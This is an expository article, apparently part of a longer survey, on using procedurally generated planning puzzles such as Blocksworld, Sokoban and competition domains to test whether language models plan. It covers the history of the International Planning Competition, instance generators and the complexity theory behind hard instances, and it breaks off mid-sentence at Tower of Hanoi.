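# Procedurally generated planning tasks as tests of long-horizon planning in language-model agents

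## What a planning task is and what it would mean for a language model to plan

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to a goal. Researchers compare their planning programs on puzzles with exact rules. They usually write a generator, a program that makes as many new puzzles as they want at whatever size they choose. In recent years they have given the same puzzles to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word.

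A language model will readily write a plan for a holiday or a software project, but it is hard to say what such a plan proves. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) say they built *PlanBench*, a widely used set of planning tests, because on everyday tasks one can't easily tell a model that plans from one that draws on its general knowledge. A puzzle with exact rules and a new layout removes some, but not all, of this doubt.

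### One instance with four blocks

Planning researchers have used Blocksworld more than any other puzzle since the 1960s. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks. A single hand moves one block at a time and can only take a block that has nothing on top of it. Slaney and Thiébaux, who studied the puzzle for years, admit on their page *Blocks World* that it has little direct practical significance.

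One of the instances in *PlanBench* has four blocks. Red sits on blue, yellow sits on orange, and blue and orange stand on the table. The goal is to have orange on red. Planning programs need this in a formal notation. STRIPS, a planner from 1971, described a state as a list of the facts that hold, with every unlisted fact counting as false. PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard notation since 1998, kept the idea. The starting state is then:

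```
(on red blue)       (ontable blue)     (clear red)
(on yellow orange)  (ontable orange)   (clear yellow)
(handempty)
```

The goal is the single fact `(on orange red)`. Blocksworld has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one block on another, and unstack it again. Here is the last of them, after the PDDL file *4 Op-blocks world* but with more readable variable names:

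```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top ?under)
  :precondition (and (clear ?top) (on ?top ?under) (handempty))
  :effect (and (not (on ?top ?under)) (not (clear ?top))
               (not (handempty)) (clear ?under) (holding ?top)))
```

The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the hand can do this. The effects marked `not` come off the list and the others go onto it. Four actions solve the instance:

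| Step | Action | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack yellow from orange | holding yellow; orange clear | yellow on orange; yellow clear; hand empty |
| 2 | put down yellow | yellow on table; yellow clear; hand empty | holding yellow |
| 3 | pick up orange | holding orange | orange on table; orange clear; hand empty |
| 4 | stack orange on red | orange on red; orange clear; hand empty | holding orange; red clear |

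A checker is a program that works through such a table mechanically. If step 2 is removed, the checker stops at "pick up orange", because that action needs an empty hand and the hand still holds yellow. If step 4 is removed instead, every action is legal but the plan ends with orange still in the hand and the goal unmet. *PlanBench* contains a more basic error, in a plan that takes a yellow block off a red one and then picks the yellow block up again. The verdict there is that step 2 fails because three preconditions are unmet: yellow is not clear, the hand is not empty and yellow is not on the table. Most researchers use a program called VAL to check plans. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe how the program checked several thousand plans for a planning competition and how it can suggest repairs to a faulty plan.

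*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task as a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, γ is a transition function, s₀ is the starting state, and G is the set of goal states. The function γ(s, a) gives the state that results from taking action a in state s, and is undefined if a's preconditions fail in s. A sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T is executable if every state s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) is defined. An executable sequence is a valid plan if its last state, s_T, is in G.

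The rules of Blocksworld, with its object types, facts and actions, make up a domain. The four coloured blocks with their start and goal are one instance of it. The state space of an instance is the set of all states its objects can be in. It grows quickly as blocks are added. With the hand empty, four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways and ten blocks in about 59 million. A classical planner is a program that searches this space for a plan without using a language model. It usually guides the search with a quick estimate of how far each state is from the goal.

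GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, also solved the four-block instance, but in six actions. After putting yellow on the table, it needlessly took red off blue and put it on the table before moving orange. This plan succeeds in satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan, but fails in optimal planning, which requires a plan with the fewest actions or the smallest total of some quantity, such as time. GPT-4 gave the same six actions when instructed to minimise the time. Researchers mostly score satisficing planning by coverage, the number of instances in a test set for which a program finds a valid plan.

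### What the generator adds

A generator takes a few settings, such as the number of blocks, and draws a starting state and a goal at random. A classical planner then confirms that a solution exists and records its length. For a language model, templates turn the facts into English and the model's answer back into PDDL, and the plan validator VAL checks the result. Producing many instances takes little effort. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) used an existing generator and planner to make 9,132 Blocksworld instances of 3 to 12 blocks, with plans of 3 to 39 actions.

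A careless method of drawing Blocksworld states at random favours some arrangements over others. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote a program that gives every state the same chance, and *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) then studied how easy and hard instances are distributed among the random ones.

Procedurally generated planning tasks are useful for testing language models. Generating new instances reduces contamination, which is the presence of test questions or close variants in a model's training data. A program can check the answers, so they don't have to be graded by a human or, as often happens, a second language model. Experimenters can also make the tasks harder as models improve. For example, the Blocksworld instances in *PlanBench* have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 actions, while those in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp,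 2025) have up to 477 blocks.

However, a difficulty parameter controls difficulty only roughly. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found that the rank correlation between the number of objects in an instance and the length of its shortest plan was 0.76 in Blocksworld and 0.54 in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. The tests also lack realism, because the solver has all the facts and every action has a certain result.

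### Telling planning from retrieval

A valid plan does not by itself show that a model planned. *PlanBench* separately tests whether a model can predict the state that results from taking given actions in a given state. GPT-4 could write a working plan for the four-block instance, but when asked for the state after a single action, taking the yellow block off the orange one, it listed the blue block as clear even though the red block was still on it.

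A language model plans, as the term is used here, when it works out from the stated rules what each action would lead to and chooses among actions on that basis. It retrieves when it reproduces a plan, or the usual shape of one, because that plan went with similar text in training. Researchers can't tell which a model did from one answer, but the difference should show over many answers, and they look for it in four places.

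The most obvious evidence of planning is success on instances the model has never seen. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the instances. Four blocks allow 73 × 73 = 5,329 pairs of a start and a complete goal arrangement, and most of those differ from some other pair only in which block has which colour. The training data could therefore have included nearly all of them in some form. Ten blocks allow more than 10¹⁵ pairs, and no training set can hold more than a tiny fraction of those.

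Names should not matter either. *PlanBench* includes an obfuscated Blocksworld in which "red is on blue" becomes "object a craves object b", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and the four-action solution is "feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a". A classical planner treats this as the same instance, but the new names affect how well language models do. Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed the facts of Blocksworld without changing any of the shortest plans, and a language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. Familiar words evidently accounted for some of the model's success, but not all of it. A person told to "feast" and "succumb" would probably make more mistakes too, so a moderate drop is weaker evidence of retrieval than a collapse.

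Effort can also help distinguish search from recall. Search takes predictably longer on harder instances, while recall should take little more work than writing out the answer. GPT-4 did not behave as though it were searching, since Valmeekam and colleagues found that a shorter optimal plan did not necessarily make it more likely to succeed. Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, which makes effort easier to measure because the words can be counted. Corrêa and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more on obfuscated instances than on the originals, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). Recall alone would not explain so much extra work, but neither would a search unaffected by names, because renaming leaves the search exactly as hard as it was.

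The last element of planning is recovery from dead ends. Blocksworld tests this poorly because the hand can undo any move, so a bad move only wastes time. Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, is a better test because a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there. For Blocksworld, *PlanBench* tests replanning after an interruption. It stops a plan halfway, drops the block in the hand onto some other clear block, and requires a new plan from there. GPT-4 succeeded in 289 of 600 cases, compared with 206 of 600 when it planned from scratch, so surprises of this kind were not its main difficulty.

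An instance with no solution is a harsher test. A planner that searches the whole state space can establish that no plan exists, but a model that retrieves will tend to produce something that looks like a plan anyway. Ten of the fifty tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues set had no solution, and the systems they tested reported this in under 10% of episodes. Some of those systems were agents in the strict sense, acting step by step and able to look at the state before the next action, while others wrote a complete plan in advance.

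### A rule for the whole domain

All these tests are harder to interpret because a model may solve tasks by following a fixed rule, which falls between planning and retrieval. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, point out that one can solve every solvable Blocksworld instance by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. With m blocks, this rule takes at most 2m moves, counting each lift and placement as one move. But finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

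The rule even works on Sussman's anomaly, a problem that planners of the early 1970s failed to solve. Block C starts on A, B is on the table beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A program that achieves one of these two goals before starting on the other must undo the first to achieve the second. The rule solves the problem in three moves, putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

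Applying this rule to the four coloured blocks produces exactly GPT-4's six actions, including the unnecessary move of the red block to the table, but that does not prove that GPT-4 followed the rule. Reasoning models provide more evidence because they write out their working, and Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini using this strategy in its working for many Blocksworld instances. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) uses "scripting" to mean laying down a fixed routine such as "unstack all", and "simulation" to mean keeping track of which facts hold after each step.

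A solver that knows a simple rule for Blocksworld solves unseen instances of any size without searching. It can also cope with new names once it recognizes the familiar structure. Whether to call this planning is partly a matter of taste, but the rule often gives needlessly long plans and doesn't work in Sokoban. Tests that require shortest plans, or that use domains without a simple rule, can therefore reveal a reliance on the rule that a high score in Blocksworld would hide.

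### What "long horizon" can mean

People who call a task "long-horizon" may mean that it takes many steps, requires a lot of search, or would take a person a long time. These properties coincide less often than one might expect.

Results from Corrêa and colleagues show that a plan with more steps doesn't always take more search to find. In Miconic, a domain about an elevator that carries passengers to their floors, the classical planner LAMA solved all 45 instances, with plans of up to 1,438 actions. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor in a pattern and must not block their own way, LAMA solved only 10 of 45 instances. The longest plan it found had 62 actions, though the unsolved instances may need longer plans. An elevator can always fetch one more passenger, so a Miconic plan can grow very long without involving any hard choices. In Floortile, a mistake early in the plan may not become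 apparent until later.

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. This differs from both plan length and the amount of search a task requires. An hour of human work may involve a few decisions or hundreds, so there is no fixed rate for converting hours into either one.

There are three competing views of the results. The first, the retrieval view, is that language models reproduce patterns of plans from their training instead of searching for new ones. Valmeekam and colleagues leaned toward this view when obfuscation reduced GPT-4's success. The second, the execution view, is that models often have a sound method but fail at long tasks because small errors accumulate as they carry it out. The third is that the strongest current models may now be able to plan. Corrêa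 and colleagues conclude this from tests on 360 new instances, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best of three classical planners solved 234.

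## Planning competitions and their task generators, 1998 to 2023

The classical planners that Corrêa and colleagues compared with Gemini, and the domains they used, grew out of the International Planning Competition. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, organised the first competition in Pittsburgh in June 1998. Until then, planning researchers had mostly tested their programs on examples they chose themselves, often in a notation that no other program could read. McDermott and a committee designed the PDDL language so that all the contestants' programs could use the same files. Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) wrote in its manual, *Pddl*, that they hoped it would lead to standard problem sets in comparable notations.

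According to the results page of the International Planning Competition (1998), five planners entered, and the contestants had two or three days on site to run the first round and could adjust their programs during it. Four of the planners attempted 140 instances in plain STRIPS, but 52 of these were solved by none of them. The organisers therefore set fewer and more manageable instances for the second round, when contestants could no longer adjust their programs. No planner was the clear winner. HSP solved the most instances in the first round (82), IPP solved the most in the second (11), and two others had the best average times. Many of the plans had 30 or 40 actions, and some had more than 100.

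The rules are stricter now. In the 2023 competition, entrants submitted their code and the organisers ran it on every instance with 8 GiB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes, or 5 minutes in the contest for speed (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023 International Planning Competition*). Entrants could see their planners' results on some of the instances so they could fix bugs, but the organisers read each fix to make sure it didn't tune the planner to those instances. The time and memory limits are essential because the state space of a classical instance is finite, so a planner without them could solve any solvable instance by searching every state.

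Since 2004 the competition has had separate contests for satisficing and optimal planning. Hoffmann and Edelkamp (2011), in *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4*, explain that a single contest was unfair to optimal planners, which were "essentially solving a different problem". In most benchmark domains a known method finds a valid plan in polynomial time, but finding a shortest one is NP-complete.

Scoring also differs between contests. An optimal planner gets one point for each instance it solves. A satisficing planner gets C\*/C, where C is the cost of its best plan and C\* is the cost of a reference plan, so a plan with twice the reference cost earns half a point. In the 2023 speed contest, a planner that solved an instance in T seconds, with T between 1 and 300, scored 1 − log(T)/log(300). Each doubling of the time lowers this score by about 0.12.

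### A transport problem in disguise

One of the 1998 domains, Mystery, is about people's "pains" and "pleasures", which crave various foods. It is really about delivering cargo:

| Word in the PDDL file | Meaning |
|---|---|
| food | a place |
| pleasure | a vehicle |
| pain | a piece of cargo |
| craves | is at |
| fears | is inside |
| eats | has a road to |
| overcome, feast, succumb | load, drive, unload |

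A fact such as "the headache craves rice" means that a certain parcel is at a certain place. Provinces stand for amounts of fuel, and planets for free space in a vehicle. Each place has its own fuel supply, and a vehicle uses one unit of it whenever it leaves. A wasted trip can therefore strand cargo permanently. A companion domain, Mprime, disguises its terms in the same way and adds an action for moving fuel between places.

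Renaming the objects in a transport problem made no difference to the planners, but it could affect the people tuning them. A contestant with two days for last-minute tuning might well have added a trick for transport problems after seeing trucks and roads, but would have found that harder after seeing pleasures and foods. The obfuscated Blocksworld in *PlanBench* reuses McDermott's vocabulary, but does so to disguise the problem from the language model being tested.

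### From Graphplan to portfolios

Most of the planners of 1998 built on Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst had introduced three years earlier. Graphplan builds a layer of the facts that could be true after one step, then another for two steps, and so on. In each layer, it marks pairs of facts that can't both be true. In the four-block instance, the hand could be holding the red block or the yellow block after one step, but not both. Once all the goal facts appear in a layer without a conflict, Graphplan searches backwards through the layers for a plan. If it finds none, it adds another layer.

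Henry Kautz and Bart Selman had proposed a different method, planning as satisfiability, in 1992. It turns the question "is there a plan with n steps?" into a large logical formula, with variables for statements such as "yellow is on the table after step 2". A general-purpose solver then looks for true or false values for the variables that satisfy the formula. If such values exist, the planner extracts the plan from them, and if not, it tries n + 1 steps.

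This method did well again in 2004. Hoffmann and Edelkamp report that SATPLAN, which uses it, was the only optimal planner to solve all 50 small instances of a domain about restoring power after a fault, and that it also beat most of the satisficing planners there. In Satellite, a domain about pointing space telescopes, SATPLAN was the best optimal planner but solved only 11 of 36 instances, while many satisficing planners had no serious trouble with the same set.

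HSP differed from the other planners in the 1998 competition by using heuristic search, which explores the most promising states first. For speed, it estimated a state's distance to the goal as if actions never made any fact false. Torralba and Croitoru jokingly place HSP in the "stone age of heuristic search planning" in their lecture slides, *Planning Systems and the IPC*. FF, the outstanding automatic planner of 2000, used a better estimate of the same kind. It found a plan for the simplified problem, used that plan's length as the distance, and tried the plan's first actions before any others.

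Fast Downward, which entered in 2004, first rewrites the instance. For example, it keeps one variable for a truck's location instead of a separate fact for every place the truck might be. It then uses the links between such variables to guide the search. A version of it was the only satisficing planner to solve all 50 small power instances, and it was far ahead on the large ones.

LAMA, built on Fast Downward, added landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. In the four-block instance, "orange is clear" is a landmark because no plan can move the orange block until it is clear. LAMA counts the landmarks not yet reached and combines that count with an estimate like FF's. After finding a first plan, it keeps searching for better ones until time runs out. It won the satisficing contest in 2011.

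No single method worked well in every domain, so researchers began to combine them. A portfolio is a planner that divides its 30 minutes among several programs, or picks one after examining the instance. Seipp, Sievers and Hutter's *Fast Downward Cedalion* describes an algorithm that automatically builds a portfolio, step by step, from a set of training instances. Teams described 25 of the 65 entries in the classical contests of 2023 as portfolios. Taitler and colleagues give the two usual complaints, that a portfolio may owe its success mostly to one component and that its results are harder to learn from. They still admitted portfolios, because people would have been tempted to get around any definition. LAMA also runs several searches with different estimates, though few people call it a portfolio.

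The 2023 results make it hard to say how much progress planners had made. Ragnarok, the portfolio that won the optimal contest, solved 77 instances. A blind search, which uses no estimate of distance to the goal, solved 50 and did at least as well as more than half of the entries. Many entries suffered because they handled one feature of PDDL badly, and the Rubik's Cube domain could not be solved without that feature. No entry in the speed contest scored higher than LAMA, which the organisers ran only as a baseline, and only three did in the satisficing contest. All seven domains were new to the competition, and the newer planners may have been too closely fitted to earlier domains, though the organisers warn that seven domains cannot represent all possible tasks.

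### Making sure that an instance has a solution

In *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning*, Torralba, Seipp and Sievers (2021) write an instance as G(ρ, r), where G is the generator, ρ is the list of parameter values and r is a random seed, a number that fixes all the random draws.

In Nomystery, an undisguised relative of Mystery, one truck delivers packages with a limited supply of fuel. The generator's settings include the number of locations, packages and roads, and the most fuel that any road can use. If the generator also chose the truck's starting fuel at random, many instances would have no solution. It therefore calculates the minimum fuel needed and multiplies it by a number C, the "constrainedness", which is at least 1. If the minimum is 100 units and C is 1.1, the truck starts with 110 and can make very few detours. If C is 2.0, it can waste half its fuel and still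 succeed.

Sokoban needs another approach, because deciding whether an arbitrary warehouse can be solved is PSPACE-complete. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023) describe the method in *IPC 2023*, their slides on that year's Learning Track. The generator sends the player to each box in turn and has it push the box around, up to a maximum number of moves. It then adds walls only on squares that this walk never touched, so the walk remains a solution. The generator's settings are the size of the grid and the number of boxes.

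In domains with a simple general strategy, the organisers can run it to generate plans. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas wrote a special-purpose solver for each of their ten domains, generated a plan for every instance, and validated the plans with two separate programs.

### Small instances for training, large ones for the test

The Learning Track is a contest for planners that train on a domain and then solve unseen instances of it. It ran in 2008, 2011 and 2014. In those editions, entrants trained their systems on their own machines, and the test instances were usually about as hard as the training instances. A system could therefore do well by tuning its settings to instances of that difficulty.

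For 2023 the organisers ran the training themselves, with no human help allowed. Each system got about 99 easy instances per domain, around ten of them handwritten, and had 24 hours and 32 GiB of memory to learn from them. It then faced 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard instances, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB for each. The difference in size was large:

| Domain | Difficulty parameter | Easy | Medium | Hard |
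|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | blocks | 5–30 | 35–150 | 160–500 |
| Sokoban | boxes | 1–4 | 5–35 | 40–80 |
| Miconic | passengers | 1–10 | 20–80 | 50–500 |
| Spanner | nuts to tighten | 1–5 | 15–50 | 50–250 |

Memorising solutions to instances with 30 blocks would be of little help on instances with 500. Corrêa and colleagues later drew on the same track to test language models.

Six teams entered, and even the winner scored below LAMA, a planner that does no learning. The winner, GOFAI, learns which actions are likely to matter and leaves the rest out of the search. It scored 508.5 out of a possible 900, compared with 517.6 for LAMA and 574.1 for a portfolio of planners from the same year. Muninn, a neural network, scored 226.3, but its builders had designed it for graphics processors and the contest ran on ordinary ones. ASNets, also a neural network, scored 29.1, and another system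 learned nothing usable in any domain.

Yet nine of the ten domains have a strategy short enough to fit on a slide. In Spanner, a worker walks down a corridor to a gate, can't turn back, and must tighten the nuts at the gate with spanners that break after one use. Picking up enough spanners on the way solves every instance. LAMA scored 30.0 out of 90 in this domain, which is what a planner would get for perfect plans on the 30 easy instances and no plans for the rest. When LAMA estimates the distance to the goal, it ignores the facts that actions remove, so it treats spanners as reusable and counts one as enough. Floortile, where LAMA did poorly in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, also has a short strategy. Each robot paints one column from the top down, and then one robot paints the remaining columns in the same way.

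### Bad benchmarks and automatic scaling

The 1998 organisers numbered the instances in each domain by increasing difficulty, but warned that they could not guarantee this order for generated instances. Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2011), in *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, point out that five of the seven domains in 1998 and three of the six in 2002 were variants of transport. Earlier work by Hoffmann, who had helped build the heuristic search planner FF, suggested that heuristic search owed much of its "spectacular performance" to such similarities, an awkward finding for research into general methods. For the 2004 competition, he and his colleagues instead adapted five real applications, from airport ground traffic to oil pipelines, though they concede that the simplifications were sometimes drastic.

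Some domains hardly test planning. In Movie, from 1998, instances of every size have the same reachable states, and larger instances only add more actions with the same effect. In the plain STRIPS version of Miconic, the elevator domain, the planner tells each passenger when to get in and out. Hoffmann and colleagues say this makes the domain only marginally similar to controlling a real elevator.

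The notation can also change the length of a plan, so plan lengths from two encodings of the same task are evidently not comparable. In the 2004 power domain, a set of rules determines the flow of electricity from the positions of the switches. Some planners did not support such rules, so the organisers made a version that replaces them with extra actions. Hoffmann and Edelkamp found one instance in which a planner needed 180 actions in this version, while another planner solved the original in 7. They think poor planning is very unlikely to explain the difference.

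Tuning planners to known domains also caused problems. The 2000 and 2002 competitions had a separate track for planners openly tailored to each domain, but nobody could say how to measure the effort that went into the tailoring. The track ended in 2004, when no one signed up.

By 2020 researchers were using the large collection of instances from past competitions as their standard test set. Torralba, Seipp and Sievers list its flaws in *Automatic Configuration of Benchmark Sets for Classical Planning*, including duplicates, unsolvable instances and modelling errors. The number of instances per domain ranged from 5 to 150, so a total score gave some domains thirty times the weight of others. Modern planners solved every instance in many domains, while optimal planners solved none in some others.

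A less obvious flaw is difficulty that rises too fast, which can hide differences between planners. If each instance takes three times as long as the one before, a planner that solves one in 250 seconds would need 750 seconds for the next. A planner twice as fast would need 375 seconds, so with a limit of 300 seconds both would fail that instance and have the same coverage. In Barman, a domain about mixing cocktails, the old instances came in groups of equal difficulty, and each group took about ten times as long to solve as the one before.

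Torralba and colleagues wrote a program, Autoscale, to choose better settings for the generators. The user specifies which parameters may grow and within what limits, and Autoscale proposes sequences in which they grow steadily. For Nomystery it chose 5 locations and 9 packages for the first instance, then 6 and 10, 7 and 11, 8 and 13, and so on. It runs several planners on sample instances, records the best time for each instance, and favours sequences in which that time grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 at each step. From the best sequences it picks 30 settings, some easy enough for a simple baseline planner and some that should be too hard for any current planner. The final instances are generated from new random seeds so that the set doesn't favour the planners used to choose the settings.

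The new instances can change which planner looks best. Torralba and colleagues give this example of coverage in four domains, where Dual-BFWS and OLCFF are planners from 2018:

| Domain | LAMA, old set | Dual-BFWS, old set | OLCFF, old set | LAMA, new set | Dual-BFWS, new set | OLCFF, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 14 | 16 |
| Driverlog | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
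| Rovers | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| Snake | 5 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 19 | 16 |
| Total | 70 | 80 | 77 | 68 | 66 | 85 |

Dual-BFWS is best or tied for best in every domain of the old set, but only because three of the domains are too easy to reveal differences between the planners. It ranks last overall on the new set.

Autoscale was tuned with planners from 2014 and earlier, then tested with planners from 2018. In Blocksworld, all eight of the newer satisficing planners solved all 35 old instances, but each solved only between 6 and 21 of the 30 new ones. The gain was smaller for optimal planning. The new set distinguished more pairs of planners than the old one in 12 of 26 domains, and fewer in 9. In Miconic, Autoscale did not improve the test for satisficing planners, because every planner still solved every instance.

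Autoscale relies on the user to know which parameters make a domain harder. In Nomystery, adding packages usually makes an instance harder, but adding fuel can make it easier, so the program holds the fuel parameter, C, fixed within each sequence. Raising a grid's width and height together multiplies the number of squares, so Torralba and colleagues listed the possible grids in order of area and used the parameter to step through the list.

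## What makes a generated planning task hard

Some of the knowledge that users must give Autoscale comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Researchers can use it to prove that a domain contains very hard instances and to explain what makes them hard. It is much less useful for judging how hard a particular generated instance is, so generator designers also use other methods to control difficulty.

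### Memory, time and Bylander's theorem

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a program can try the possible solutions one at a time and erase each before writing the next. A program with little memory can run for a very long time, because even 100 bits can pass through more than 10³⁰ different states before repeating one.

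Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS instance has any plan is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem is in PSPACE and that every other PSPACE problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists assume that no such algorithm exists, though Bylander notes that nobody had proved this.

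A program can decide whether a plan exists using little memory, so memory is not the obstacle. Take an instance with 20 facts. Each fact is true or false, so there are 2²⁰ states, or about a million. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2²⁰ actions. The program can pick a state as the plan's midpoint and check whether each half is possible in at most 2¹⁹ actions. It splits those halves in the same way, and after 20 splits it only has to check single actions. It stores at most about 20 levels of this process, with a few states of 20 bits at each level. But it may have to try every state as the midpoint at every level, which could take more than 10¹²⁰ steps, so the program is impractical.

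For the other half of the proof, Bylander translated computations into planning instances. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a list of rules. Suppose that the machine is at square 5 in state q and reads the symbol x, and that its rule is to write y, move right and enter state r. Three STRIPS actions reproduce this step:

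| Action | Facts required | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule | head at 5 in state q; square 5 holds x | rule under way | head at 5 in state q |
| Write | rule under way; square 5 holds x | square 5 holds y | square 5 holds x |
| Move | rule under way; square 5 holds y | head at 6 in state r | rule under way |

The goal is a fact that becomes true only if the machine accepts its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. If the machine uses a polynomial number of tape squares, the instance needs only a polynomial number of facts and actions, however long the machine runs.

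These actions have at most two preconditions and two effects each, so they are simpler than "unstack" in Blocksworld, which has three preconditions and five effects. Bylander looked for restrictions that would make planning easy and found that only extremely severe ones did. Even with one precondition and one effect per action, planning is NP-hard. It was still unknown whether this case is also in NP when *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) investigated the question on small instances.

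### A counter that needs 2ⁿ − 1 steps

A plan is easy to check step by step, but it may be far longer than the description of its task. A binary counter shows how this can happen. Let n facts stand for n bits, where a true fact means 1 and a false fact means 0. All the bits start at 0, and the goal is to have them all at 1. There is one action for each bit. Action i requires bit i to be 0 and all the lower bits to be 1. It switches bit i on and all the lower bits off, just as adding one to 0111 gives 1000. With three bits, the plan is:

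| Step | Action | Bits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | switch on bit 1 | 001 |
| 2 | switch on bit 2 | 010 |
| 3 | switch on bit 1 | 011 |
| 4 | switch on bit 3 | 100 |
| 5 | switch on bit 1 | 101 |
| 6 | switch on bit 2 | 110 |
| 7 | switch on bit 1 | 111 |

The n-bit counter has to pass through every number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, so the plan has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. No instance with n facts can need a longer plan, since this one already visits every state. With 20 bits, the actions have only 420 preconditions and effects in total, but the plan has 1,048,575 steps.

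Yet the solver never has to make a choice, because exactly one action is legal in every state, the one for the lowest bit that is still 0. A deterministic Turing machine also leaves no choice, but there is no known general shortcut for predicting where it will end up. The counter is easy because anyone who sees the pattern can predict the outcome without going through the steps.

### Puzzle pieces as logic gates

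Bylander's theorem covers planning problems in which each instance can have its own set of actions. But a generator keeps a domain's rules fixed and varies only the objects, the start and the goal, so each domain needs its own complexity proof. Several of the best-known proofs are about puzzles.

In Rush Hour, cars and trucks on a crowded grid can move only forwards and backwards, and the aim is to get one particular car out. The commercial game has a 6 × 6 grid, but Flake and Baum (2002) proved in *Rush Hour is PSPACE-complete* that for an n × n grid, deciding whether the car can get out is PSPACE-complete. They built logic circuits out of cars, with two kinds of switch and a way for the circuits' wires to cross.

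Hearn and Demaine's *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* gives a simpler construction that also works for other puzzles. It starts from a logical formula such as "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true". One can test such a formula by looking for a suitable y when x is false, and again when x is true. Deciding whether formulas of this type are true is PSPACE-complete.

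Hearn and Demaine turn the formula into a network of arrows. Each arrow has a weight of 1 or 2, and the arrows pointing into any junction must have a total weight of at least 2. A move reverses one arrow without breaking this rule. Two kinds of junction are enough:

- An AND junction joins two arrows of weight 1 and one of weight 2. The heavy arrow can point outwards only if both light arrows point inwards.
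- An OR junction joins three arrows of weight 2. Any one of them can point outwards if at least one of the others points inwards.

They use these junctions to build a part for each variable, with a latch that holds the variable's value. The part for a "for every" variable has a second latch, which records that the formula was true when the variable was false. The signal passes on only if the formula is then also true with the variable set to true. One chosen arrow at the end of the network can be reversed exactly when the whole formula is true.

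The last step is to build the junctions out of cars. In the AND junction for Rush Hour, car C can slide in only after cars A and B have both slid out. The space they leave lets cars D and E move down, which frees car F to move out of C's way. In the OR junction, if either A or B slides out, another car has enough room to move and let C in. The signal that travels through the puzzle is an empty space. If the formula has k "for every" variables, the cars have to go through all 2ᵏ combinations of the variables' values, much as the counter goes through its numbers.

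The same method works for ordinary sliding-block puzzles, even if all the blocks are dominoes and the goal is only to move one particular block. If all the blocks are single squares, however, a simple method solves the puzzle in polynomial time. Their paper left open the case of Rush Hour with one-square cars. *1 × 1 Rush Hour with Fixed Blocks is PSPACE-complete* (Brunner, Chung and colleagues, 2020) settled the version in which some blocks can't move. Small changes to the rules can thus make a domain easy or hard, so a new domain's resemblance to a familiar one is a poor guide to its difficulty.

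### Dead ends in Sokoban

Culberson (1997), in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, built a warehouse that imitates a Turing machine. The positions of certain boxes represent the symbols on the tape, and the player walks through corridors that correspond to the machine's rules. If the machine accepts, the number of moves in the solution grows in proportion to the input's length plus the number of steps the machine takes.

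The construction depends on pushes in Sokoban that the player can't undo. A box in a corner is stuck, and so are two boxes side by side against a wall, since each occupies the square where the player would have to stand to push the other along the wall. If such boxes are not on storage squares, the puzzle can't be solved. Culberson uses irreversible pushes to make a one-way passage. The player can go through it in one direction as often as necessary. Going the other way requires a push that is legal but makes the puzzle unsolvable, because the box can't be moved back.

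A domain can be PSPACE-complete without dead ends, as Rush Hour and sliding-block puzzles are, since the player can undo any move. But dead ends make mistakes more serious, because a Sokoban player may have made the puzzle unsolvable 50 moves before noticing. All the later moves can still be legal, so a checker that only tests preconditions finds no error until the plan ends without reaching the goal. A model that writes its whole plan at once has to foresee the consequences of each push before committing to it.

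### Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld and Sokoban

Tower of Hanoi has a stack of N disks of different sizes and three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a disk on a smaller one, and has to transfer the whole stack to another peg. This takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. A short rule produces all of them:

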